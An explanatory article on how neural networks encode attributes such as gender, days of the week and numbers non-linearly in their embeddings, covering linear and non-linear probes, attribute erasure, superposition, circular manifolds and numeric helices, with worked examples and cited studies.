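# Non-linear encoding in neural network embeddings: why attributes are hard to find, locate and remove

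## What does it mean for an embedding to store an attribute?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The list a layer produces for a given input is the input's *embedding* at that layer, also called a representation or activation vector. In a large language model, an embedding has thousands of entries, or coordinates, and programmers don't assign meanings to them. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to improve its outputs, and the resulting embeddings carry many properties of the input at once, such as a text's topic, its tone, and the gender of the person it describes. An *attribute* is a property that somebody wants to read from an embedding or remove from it. Many papers call it a "concept" or "feature".

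Some attributes lie along a straight direction in the embedding space, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover them. Others are encoded non-linearly, in non-linear combinations of coordinates, along curves, or in how widely the embeddings scatter, and a weighted sum recovers them only partly or not at all. This matters in practice because the most common tools for finding, locating and deleting attributes are linear. If an auditor finds no trace of gender with such a tool, the embedding may contain no information about gender, or it may encode gender non-linearly.

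Saying that an embedding stores an attribute can mean that the two are statistically dependent, that a predictor of a given kind can recover the attribute from the embedding, or that the network uses the attribute to produce its output.

### Gender in a short biography

In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 English-language biographies from a public archive of web pages. Each belongs to one of 28 occupations and has a binary gender label based on its pronouns. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the occupation from everything after the opening sentence. Their made-up example describes a nurse, Nancy Lee, who has a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient education. One classifier averages pretrained word embeddings. Another is a recurrent network that reads the words in both directions and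 takes a weighted sum of its internal states. Both turn the biography into a single vector, from which they have to predict "nurse" but not Nancy Lee's gender.

Gender may still be in the vector, and the most obvious source is the word "she". De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the texts, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from what remained. They used a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, so that guessing would score 50%. A simple classifier that sees only which words occur scored 65.5%, and a recurrent network scored 68.2%. The network put most weight on words such as "women", "husband" and "mother". Because the network was trained from scratch to predict gender, its score measures the clues in the texts, not whether the embedding inside an occupation classifier contains them.

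### Dependence, prediction and use

An embedding and an attribute are dependent when knowing the embedding changes the probabilities of the attribute's values. The usual measure of dependence is mutual information, I(Z; H), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the attribute Z, in bits, from knowing the embedding H. It is zero exactly when Z and H are independent, and at most one bit when Z has two equally common values. Computation cannot increase it, so the embedding of a biography carries no more information about gender than the biography does, and the network's output carries no more than the embedding. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing attributes from embeddings, concludes that a network can use an attribute only if its embeddings and the attribute are dependent.

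However, an embedding can easily depend on an attribute. One that held only the occupation from these biographies would still depend on gender. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) reports that occupation alone predicts gender in them with 62% accuracy. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7% accuracy according to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), though the two figures may come from different samples.

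The tool for testing dependence, and for saying something more specific about it, is the *probe*: a separate model that learns to predict the attribute from embeddings. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the procedure. The researcher takes a trained network, leaves it unchanged, and records the embedding of each input at a chosen layer. The probe trains on some of these embeddings together with their labels, and the researcher then scores it on others. A *linear probe* computes only a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant,

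s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b,

and predicts one value of the attribute when s is positive and the other when it is negative. Logistic regression, the most common choice, also turns s into a probability. The weights w form a direction in the space of embeddings, and the score measures how far an embedding reaches along it. A *non-linear probe* can combine coordinates in other ways. Usually it is a small neural network of its own, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP.

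If a probe reliably beats the constant guess on fresh embeddings, the embeddings and the attribute are statistically dependent, and a probe of that class can detect the attribute. Failure proves much less, because another probe might have succeeded. Belinkov stresses that the score depends on the probe, the network and the data used to train each of them. For the linear case, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) defines representation relative to a given network, layer, attribute, set of inputs and error tolerance. The network represents the attribute linearly at that layer if some weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, plus a constant, matches the attribute on those inputs within the tolerance.

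An embedding can store an attribute whether or not the network uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, yet probes could still predict the property from the embeddings. Similarly, a biography classifier might encode gender in every layer without gender affecting the occupation it predicts.

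To test for use one needs an *intervention*, which changes an embedding while the network runs so that the researcher can see how the output changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe two common forms. Amnesic probing trains a linear probe and then subtracts from each embedding h its component along the probe's direction w:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

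With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which removes the coordinate that the probe relied on. If the predictions of "nurse" and "surgeon" now shift, they depended on that component. Activation patching instead copies the component from one input's embedding into another's, say from a man's biography into Nancy Lee's, to test whether the output changes accordingly. The subtraction may leave some of the attribute behind or damage a different one. With either method, an unchanged output does not prove that the network ignored the attribute, because it may have used a second copy stored elsewhere.

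Early experiments with such methods had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which using a probe to adjust a language model's embeddings improved its subject-verb agreement on test sentences. In another, removing easily read properties, such as parts of speech, did not always hurt the model much. These results are compatible because networks use only some of the properties that probes can read.

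The evidence for the biographies is coarser. De-Arteaga and colleagues swapped gendered words in the text, such as "she" for "he", and the predicted occupation changed for 4.6% of biographies with the recurrent network and 12.2% with the averaged word embeddings. The altered texts also lacked first names, so the swap may not account for the whole effect. Because the swap changes the input, it shows that gendered words influence the prediction, but not in which layer or in what form gender affects it.

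### Four points that defeat a linear probe

Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and there are four equally common biographies. The women's biographies are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the men's are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The sign of the product x₁x₂ then gives the attribute, gender, with positive for women and negative for men.

| Embedding | Attribute | Prediction of the cut x₁ + x₂ > 1 | Product x₁x₂ |
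|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | + | − (wrong) | 1 |
| (1, −1) | − | − | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | − | − | −1 |

The average of the two women's points is (0, 0), and so is the average of the two men's, so logistic regression can do no better than guessing. It chooses its weights to minimise the logarithmic loss, which is log(1 + e^(−s)) for a woman with score s and log(1 + e^s) for a man. The women's scores are b + w₁ + w₂ and b − w₁ − w₂, which average b, and the men's scores also average b. Because the loss is convex (it curves upwards), the average loss over two scores is never below the loss at their average. The average loss is therefore at least log(1 + e^(−b)) for the women and at least log(1 + e^b) for the men. A probe gets exactly these losses if it sets both weights to zero, which gives every biography the same score b. The best b is 0, which gives every biography a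 probability of one half and a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, the lowest that any choice of weights can reach.

*LEACE* proves the general version. No linear predictor beats the best constant guess under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean embedding. The paper calls this linear guardedness.

Accuracy behaves differently, because counting errors is not a convex loss. The cut in the table, which predicts "woman" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, gets three of the four points right, while a constant guess gets two. No straight cut gets all four. Both women's scores would have to be positive and both men's negative, but each pair averages to b, which cannot be both positive and negative. Logistic regression will not settle on the three-out-of-four cut. With the score s = x₁ + x₂ − 1, its average loss is about 0.997, well above 0.693, because it gives a high probability to the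 wrong label for the point it misclassifies. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether a linear probe finds anything here if one reports loss and the other reports the best achievable accuracy.

The product x₁x₂ classifies all four correctly. An MLP can do the same without multiplying x₁ and x₂, using just two hidden units. One unit outputs x₁ + x₂ when that is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x₁ − x₂. Their sum is 2 for the women and 0 for the men.

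So the embedding determines gender completely, with a mutual information of one bit, although neither coordinate alone carries any information about it. The best linear probe under logarithmic loss has zero weights and predicts gender no better than chance. Whether a network uses the attribute depends on its later layers, which could compute the two hidden units just described as easily as a probe can. Amnesic probing with the linear probe could not reveal such use, because zero weights give no direction to subtract and the procedure leaves the attribute intact.

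As a working definition, an attribute is *linearly encoded* in an embedding to the extent that a linear probe can predict it, and *non-linearly encoded* to the extent that only a non-linear probe can. Many attributes will be partly both. Whether an encoding counts as linear depends on the coordinates and the label. For example, a linear probe can predict gender perfectly if the product of x₁ and x₂ is added as a third coordinate, and it can predict the sign of x₁ from x₁ alone.

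### Directions, superposition and manifolds

Expectations about how common such cases are usually start from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the claim that networks encode features as directions in embedding space. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, or "all or the vast majority" of them in the slightly softer wording of *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), while the weak form covers some. Researchers dispute how to state and test either form, but the basic idea is that an embedding is roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input. If there is a direction for gender, moving an embedding along it should change the gender and little else.

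The directions need not be at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy". With made-up numbers, let "cat" be (1, 0) and "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives 1 on "cat" and 0 on "happy", and a probe with weights (0, 1.25) does the reverse, so both features can be read perfectly despite the overlap.

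That trick is no longer exact when there are more features than dimensions. *Superposition* means encoding more features than dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, three features in two dimensions can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly like the spokes of a wheel. To read a feature, we multiply the embedding by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Counting a feature as present when its reading is positive gives the right answer in both cases. But if all three are present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same embedding as when none are. Superposition fits more features into an embedding but makes their readings interfere, so it is useful when few features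 are active at a time. For large language models it remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that the main observation behind it, single coordinates that respond to several unrelated things, can also arise in networks that have enough dimensions for all their features.

A *manifold* is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional smooth shape that embeddings lie on or near. For example, the seven days of the week might be evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97), and so on round to Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Each day has two coordinates, but its angle alone fixes its position, so the circle is a one-dimensional manifold in a two-dimensional space. Every day on the circle has two equally close neighbours, as Monday has Sunday and Tuesday, whereas if the days were evenly spaced along a straight line, the first and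 last would each have a neighbour on only one side.

A linear probe can still read some attributes from points that lie on a curve. The cut x₁ > 0.8 separates Monday from the other six days, and another straight cut separates the weekend from the working week. But a weighted sum of the coordinates cannot give the day's number from one to seven. It also cannot pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, because a straight line through a circle can only cut off a run of neighbouring days.

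## Why would a network encode an attribute non-linearly?

A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, then passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. If an attribute has a direction of its own, a single weighted sum in the next layer can extract it. The product x₁x₂ in the four-point example requires two hidden units and a further layer to add them up. On this reasoning, training should favour encoding attributes as directions, since later layers can extract them with less computation. Lee and colleagues regard that explanation as largely speculative, although there is something closer to a proof for the last layer of a language model.

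### The softmax argument for straight directions

A language model turns its last-layer embedding h into a probability for every possible next word. Each word y has a vector of its own, u(y), called its unembedding vector, and the model computes

p(y) = exp(h·u(y)) / Σ exp(h·u(y′)),

where the sum runs over all words y′. This function is the softmax. Dividing the probabilities of two words cancels the sum, which leaves

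ln [p(king) / p(queen)] = h·(u(king) − u(queen)).

The log-odds between two words are therefore a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, however convoluted the earlier layers are.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) builds on this. In its simplified picture of language, each word expresses a set of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male, and the preceding text settles some of them and leaves the rest open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Suppose the model gives a male word the same odds against its female counterpart in every context that leaves gender open, whatever else the two words express. Then u(king) − u(queen) and u(man) − u(woman) have the same inner product with the embedding of every such context, so the two differences are equal within the space that these embeddings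 span, and gender has a single direction there. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent in the training text, which is a strong assumption. In the biographies of the previous section, for example, occupation alone predicts gender better than chance.

Their second proof does not assume equal odds. It concerns contexts that determine gender, where the probability of the wrong word should be zero. The softmax never reaches zero, so training can always lower the loss further by lengthening the differences between unembedding vectors. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of the problem, with one fixed embedding for "male" contexts and one for "female" contexts. Each difference, such as u(king) − u(queen), must have a large positive dot product with the first embedding and a large negative one with the second. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains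 the network, turns each difference towards the direction that separates the two embeddings by the widest margin. Because the two embeddings are the same for every pair of words, all the differences end up parallel. If the embeddings are trained too, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the embeddings also lines up with that direction.

Both results are theorems, but the second covers only a small part of real training. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 or more, where 1 means exactly parallel. In Meta's LLaMA-2, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentence lined up better with related differences between words than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations.

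The theory also fits poorly with experiments. The softmax acts on the last layer, so the proofs don't explain linear structure in earlier layers, yet Lee and colleagues find that experiments usually report the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, linear probes for hallucination, sycophancy and four other behaviours worked best at layer 15. The non-linear encodings in Lee and colleagues' survey turned up most often in the last layer, where the theory favours linear ones. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

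### Crowding

One reason a network might encode an attribute non-linearly is that its embedding has too few dimensions to encode every attribute linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* assumes the linear representation hypothesis and considers an embedding with d coordinates, where at most k of the m features are active in any one input. It compares how large d must be for a linear decoder and for an unrestricted one to recover the strength of every feature to within a small error ε.

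A linear probe for one feature returns that feature's strength plus interference from each other active feature, proportional to the overlap between the probe's weights and the other feature's direction. In the worst case all the interference adds up, so keeping the total error below ε with k active features requires each overlap to stay below about ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions in d dimensions is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k shows that about k² log m / ε² dimensions are enough for linear decoding.

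The paper also proves that no arrangement of features does much better. For a fixed ε, linear decoding requires d to be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). If d is smaller, every sufficiently large group of features contains two that interfere with each other. Counting these pairs shows that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with it. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k together makes the reading inaccurate.

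If the decoder doesn't have to be linear, a d of the order of k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. The decoder finds the set of strengths with the smallest total magnitude that reproduces the embedding exactly. For example, with the three directions spaced like spokes, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the embedding (1, 0) could come from the first feature at strength 1 or from the other two at strength −1 each. The total magnitudes are 1 and 2, so the decoder returns the first feature alone, which is correct. No set of weighted sums can do this for all three features, because two coordinates can't give three independent values.

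The table gives the three expressions for a million features, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factors.

| Active features k | Enough for non-linear decoding | Necessary for linear decoding | Enough for linear decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 40 | 405 | 4,392 | 22,105 |

The theorems don't specify those constants, so the entries show only how the number of dimensions grows, not the actual number. When k doubles, the first column nearly doubles, while the two linear columns roughly triple and quadruple, respectively.

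The linear lower bound for on-off features still applies when the probe is given a constant and an activation function, which make it a single neuron of the next layer. Only a decoder with more steps could avoid the bound, and the paper leaves open how much a two-layer network would gain.

These results are proved, but they bear on non-linear encoding only indirectly, because the paper assumes that every feature has a direction and that only the reading is non-linear. By the working definition in the previous section, a feature in a crowded embedding still counts as non-linearly encoded if no linear probe can read it. It is conjecture that real networks are this crowded, and also that their later layers carry out anything like the decoder's search. Even with linear readers, the number of features can grow exponentially with d when k is fixed, so a network with few active features at a time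 may not need non-linear readers.

The paper also shows that the directions used to store and read a feature can be almost perpendicular, unless something limits the lengths of the two vectors. A probe's weights may therefore point in a different direction from the one the network uses to write the attribute.

### Attributes that have a shape

The days of the week form a circle because of the similarities between them. A shortage of room doesn't explain the circle, because there are only seven days.

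Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Suppose the inner product of two days' embeddings depends only on how far apart the days are around the week. Call it c₀ for a day with itself, c₁ for neighbours, c₂ for days two apart and c₃ for days three apart. In the 7-by-7 matrix of inner products, Monday's row is

c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₃, c₂, c₁

and Tuesday's is

c₁, c₀, c₁, c₂, c₃, c₃, c₂.

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant.

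An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of this matrix give the coordinates of the days along the main axes of their embeddings, and a larger eigenvalue means more variation along that axis. Try the list whose entry for day j is cos(2πnj/7), where n is a whole number. Multiplying it by the row for day i gives

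c₀ cos(2πni/7) + c₁[cos(2πn(i+1)/7) + cos(2πn(i−1)/7)] + …

with similar brackets for c₂ and c₃. Since cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 cos a cos b, every term contains the factor cos(2πni/7). The result is λₙ cos(2πni/7), where

λₙ = c₀ + 2c₁ cos(2πn/7) + 2c₂ cos(4πn/7) + 2c₃ cos(6πn/7).

So the cosine list is an eigenvector. The same steps show that the matching sine list is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue. Each of n = 1, 2 and 3 gives one such pair. The seventh eigenvector, for n = 0, is constant across the days and disappears when we subtract the average embedding.

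Up to a rotation of the axes, then, the first pair places day j at

√(2λ₁/7) · (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)),

which puts the seven days on a circle in their usual order. The second pair also draws a circle, but goes round it twice in a week, and the third goes round three times. With made-up inner products of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 1.43, 0.32 and 0.25. The first circle has a radius of 0.64 and accounts for 72% of the variation between the days, while the other two have radii of about 0.30 and 0.27. The first circle dominates because similarity falls with distance. If days two apart resembled each other most, another pair could lead, and the days would appear around its circle in a scrambled order.

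The months provably form circles if the inner products of their vectors depend only on the interval between them. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this condition to the text. They assume that how often two months occur near each other, relative to chance, also depends only on that interval. A table of these co-occurrences is then circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word only from which words occur together, produce vectors whose inner products approximate a normalised version of this table, so the months form circles. When co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the first circle is the largest, and the smaller ones add ripples to it. The matrix is not circulant for a sequence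 with two ends, such as historical years, but a related proof shows that the vectors still follow waves, which together form a rippled open curve.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) tested how well real text fits the assumption, using the months in 17 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. Replacing each pair's co-occurrence with the average for its interval still accounted for 87% of the variation. The typical step from one month to the next was 31° on the first circle and 66° on the second, where the theory predicts 30° and 60°. The paper also extends the theorem from cycles to other symmetries. For example, moving a musical chord up or down in pitch, or inverting it, leaves the co-occurrence statistics of chords in Bach's chorales roughly unchanged. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and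 minor chords, which the chord embeddings closely match.

The proofs apply to word-embedding models. For large language models, the predicted shapes resemble the observed ones, which is good evidence but not a proof. Karkada and colleagues tested word embeddings further by deleting every sentence in which two months occur together. This should have destroyed the circle if it came from those pairs alone, but it survived in embeddings of moderate dimension. Their explanation, which they support with a further model and proof, is that the time of year affects the use of many other words, and the circle comes from the months' shared relations with those words.

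*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) starts from the attribute instead of the text, treating the attribute as a set of values with distances between them. It makes two assumptions. The first is that values and embedding directions correspond one to one, without jumps. The manifold formed by the embeddings must therefore connect up in the same way as the attribute. The times of year form a closed loop, so their embeddings must too, and a straight line can't represent them without breaking the loop somewhere. The second assumption is that, for nearby values, cosine similarity falls with distance in the same way everywhere. Lengths along the manifold are then proportional to distances in the attribute.

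The tests by Modell and colleagues support the first assumption better than the second. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years take up more of its length than earlier ones. When they measured distance on the scale log(2019 − year) instead of in plain years, its correlation with length along the curve reached 0.99. They chose that scale after the plain one had failed, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks. For dates of the year in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, the obvious circular distance gave a correlation of 0.97 with no such adjustment, but only after they had reduced the embeddings to a few dimensions.

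The same paper proposes that these curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need because bending lets a linear readout compute more functions of the encoded value. If a value z is encoded along a gentle arc, a weighted sum of the coordinates can return z. If the curve also bends so that one coordinate follows z², a weighted sum can return any quadratic function of z.

An attribute can lie on a curve and still be readable by a linear probe, as the days of the week show. From the first circle alone, no linear probe can give a day's number or pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday. But the three circles together have six coordinates, and a weighted sum of these plus a constant can assign any numbers to the seven days. A linear probe given all six can therefore do both, though noise will affect it more because it has to rely on the two smaller circles.

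Modell and colleagues propose, as a working hypothesis, that networks arrange embeddings to make such readings possible. In the co-occurrence account, the same extra circles are a by-product of the text's statistics, whether or not any later layer uses them. We can't decide between the two explanations by observing the ripples.

### Attributes made from other attributes

Even if every basic attribute were encoded linearly, many combinations of them would not be. Let z₁ and z₂ be two attributes with values +1 and −1, and let the embedding be z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, where a₁ and a₂ point in different directions. The attribute "z₁ and z₂ agree" is the product z₁z₂. This is the four-point example again, so no straight cut separates its two values. A straight cut does work for the attribute "both are +1", because z₁ + z₂ − 1 is positive only when both are +1.

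The share of attribute combinations that can be read linearly falls quickly as the number of attributes grows. Two yes-or-no attributes have four combinations, which can be labelled yes or no in 16 ways, and a linear boundary can produce 14 of them. With three attributes it can produce 104 of 256, and with four, 1,882 of 65,536.

This follows from elementary algebra and holds however the network was trained, provided that the embedding contains only the basic attributes. But a network can compute the product in one layer and add the result along a separate, third direction in the next. Training presumably produces such a direction when later computation requires the product often enough, but none of the theorems above proves this.

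Jiang and colleagues describe another way for attributes to become entangled. In an example with three concepts, the model learned from contexts that concerned only the first two. The direction that switched on the second concept then differed between words, depending on their value for the first. Adding one fixed direction to an embedding would therefore work properly for only some inputs. Training on a wider range of contexts separated the two concepts. It is unknown how often the text used to train large models has similar gaps in its contexts.

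### Rare facts

The last possible explanation is frequency in the training data, since some contexts seldom occur. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied about two dozen factual relations, such as country to capital and musician to instrument. For each relation, they tested whether a single linear map, s → Ws + b, could turn the subject's middle-layer embedding into the last-layer embedding from which the model predicts the answer. They estimated W and b from eight examples by measuring how the output responds to small changes in s. They then tested the map by using it to edit a subject's embedding, for instance to make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

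They ran this on GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data, and counted how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training data. For OLMo, this count correlated with the causality score at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subject or the answer alone. Scores above 0.9 were typical once the average count passed roughly 1,000 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Public checkpoints from different stages of OLMo's training showed that it made no difference how early a relation passed the threshold.

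This result is a correlation, because Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model on altered text. Karkada and colleagues did, but with much smaller word-embedding models. Models also recall frequent facts well, and accuracy correlated with the causality score at 0.74, so the data can't cleanly separate the effect of frequency from that of learning the relation well. "Linear" also has a different sense here. A low score shows that no single linear map fits a whole relation, but the answers need not lie on a curve, and a linear probe might still read them.

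The star-constellation relation stands out, however, because the larger OLMo named the constellation correctly 84% of the time, even though star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times on average and the causality score was just 44%. The model plainly has the information, but how it retrieves it is an open question.

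## Which curved encodings have been found, and does the network use them?

Researchers make two claims about curved encodings, and each needs different evidence. The first is that the embeddings of an attribute's values lie on or near a curve, which can be checked by measuring the embeddings' positions. The second is that the network uses position on the curve, which can be tested by moving an embedding to a new position on it and checking whether the output changes to match.

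### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for curved features without choosing an attribute in advance. They started from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They expected a circle to take up many similar directions, so they grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time, and inspected the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, separate groups placed the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century in order around a circle. The method also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

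A two-dimensional shape could just be two ordinary attributes plotted against each other. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values. Real embeddings meet this definition to varying degrees, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 on both criteria. The three circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, which is high, but some other groups ranked higher.

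### Why a flat picture is weak evidence

A plot of the seven days around a circle shows only two dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and someone has to choose which two. Researchers usually choose them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. In Engels and colleagues' plots, the circle usually appears in the second and third components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

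Choosing the plane with a trained probe is riskier. A linear probe with six coordinates and a constant can assign any numbers to seven days, as the previous section showed. So unless the seven average embeddings are in a special position, a pair of linear probes can place them at the corners of a heptagon in calendar order, or in alphabetical order, whatever the network has learned. Engels and colleagues limit their probes to the first five principal components, which is a weak restriction for seven days but a much stronger one for twelve months.

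PCA ignores the labels, so nobody can tune it in this way, but it also depends on an arbitrary choice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that ranking directions by variance requires a rule for measuring lengths and angles, which a claim about linear encoding does not supply. At some points inside a language model, one can stretch a direction and adjust the weights to compensate, so that every output stays the same but PCA ranks different components first. This objection has less force for most of these plots, because they come from layer outputs, where the weights can't compensate for stretching in this way.

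Plots of averages also hide the scatter around them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, collected 49,678 short web excerpts ending in the name of a day and located the day circle in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. Embeddings of the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while the averages of neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this scatter was harmless, because the preceding text had mostly shifted the whole circle without turning it. When the researchers put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven, the scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius.

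### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions about days and months, such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral got 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. The researchers trained a probe to read each day's position on the circle from the embedding of the word "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. They then replaced Monday's position with another day's, such as Thursday's, calculated from the cosine and sine of its angle. They set the part of the embedding outside the circle's plane to its average over all the questions. If the network uses the circle to identify the day, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

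In early layers, this edit affected the answer almost as much as replacing the entire embedding with one from a Thursday question. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the question. In a test of points inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, the predicted day depended mainly on the angle.

The circle from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as a probe trained on these questions, although nobody had fitted the circle to them. Engels and colleagues compared the new and old answers' logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer led by an average of 2.01 after edits on the autoencoder's circle and 2.58 after edits with the probe. When they reused both in layer 6, the autoencoder's circle still gave a lead of 2.32, but the probe left the old answer slightly ahead.

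For days and months in these two models, both claims have support. Later layers can get the day in the question from the circle alone. The unedited network might not need the circle, though, because it may rely on a second copy of the day, which the edit would average away along with everything else outside the circle. A network can also have a circle without using it, at least for a given task. GPT-2 has circles for both days and months, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about as many as by guessing.

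### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have an order that never returns to its start, but their last digits repeat every ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in the embeddings of GPT-J. They took the output of its first layer for the numbers 0 to 360 and measured how strongly it repeated with each possible period. The clearest periods were 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component also rose roughly in a straight line. They therefore modelled the embedding of a number a as a weighted combination of a itself and

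cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this traces a helix, like a coiled spring. With four periods, it has four circles that share one straight axis, which takes nine coordinates in all. Kantamneni and Tegmark included the period of 100 partly because its signal was large and partly because people count in base 10.

On such a curve, adding a number means rotating by its angle. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36°, so 27 is at 7 × 36 = 252° and 58 is at 8 × 36 = 288°. The angles add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn. This is the position of 5, the last digit of 85. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 208.8°, and their sum of 306° is the position of 85. This circle alone is enough to identify the answer, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. Shorter periods separate them better. With a period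 of 2, all even numbers are at one point and all odd numbers are at the opposite point.

The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They ran the model on one sum, replaced the first number's embedding with the fitted helix's values for another number, and recorded how much the logit of the new answer rose. The table compares this increase with those from inserting the other number's real embedding, its first nine principal components, or a nine-term polynomial in a. Each entry is the largest effect at any layer.

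| Task | Real embedding | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the real embedding. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result can't be explained by nine coordinates being flexible enough to fit anything. Deleting the helix's dimensions damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole embedding, which is evidence that the network also needs those dimensions to add. The helix does worse than plain principal components on multiplication, integer division and the equation task, so the embeddings probably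 contain further structure that those tasks use.

The open models Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B have similar helices. In GPT-J, a few attention heads (components that move information between words), mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The patching shows that the helices carry the numbers and their sum, but it doesn't by itself show that layers 14 to 18 compute the sum by adding angles.

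### Months added as ordinary numbers

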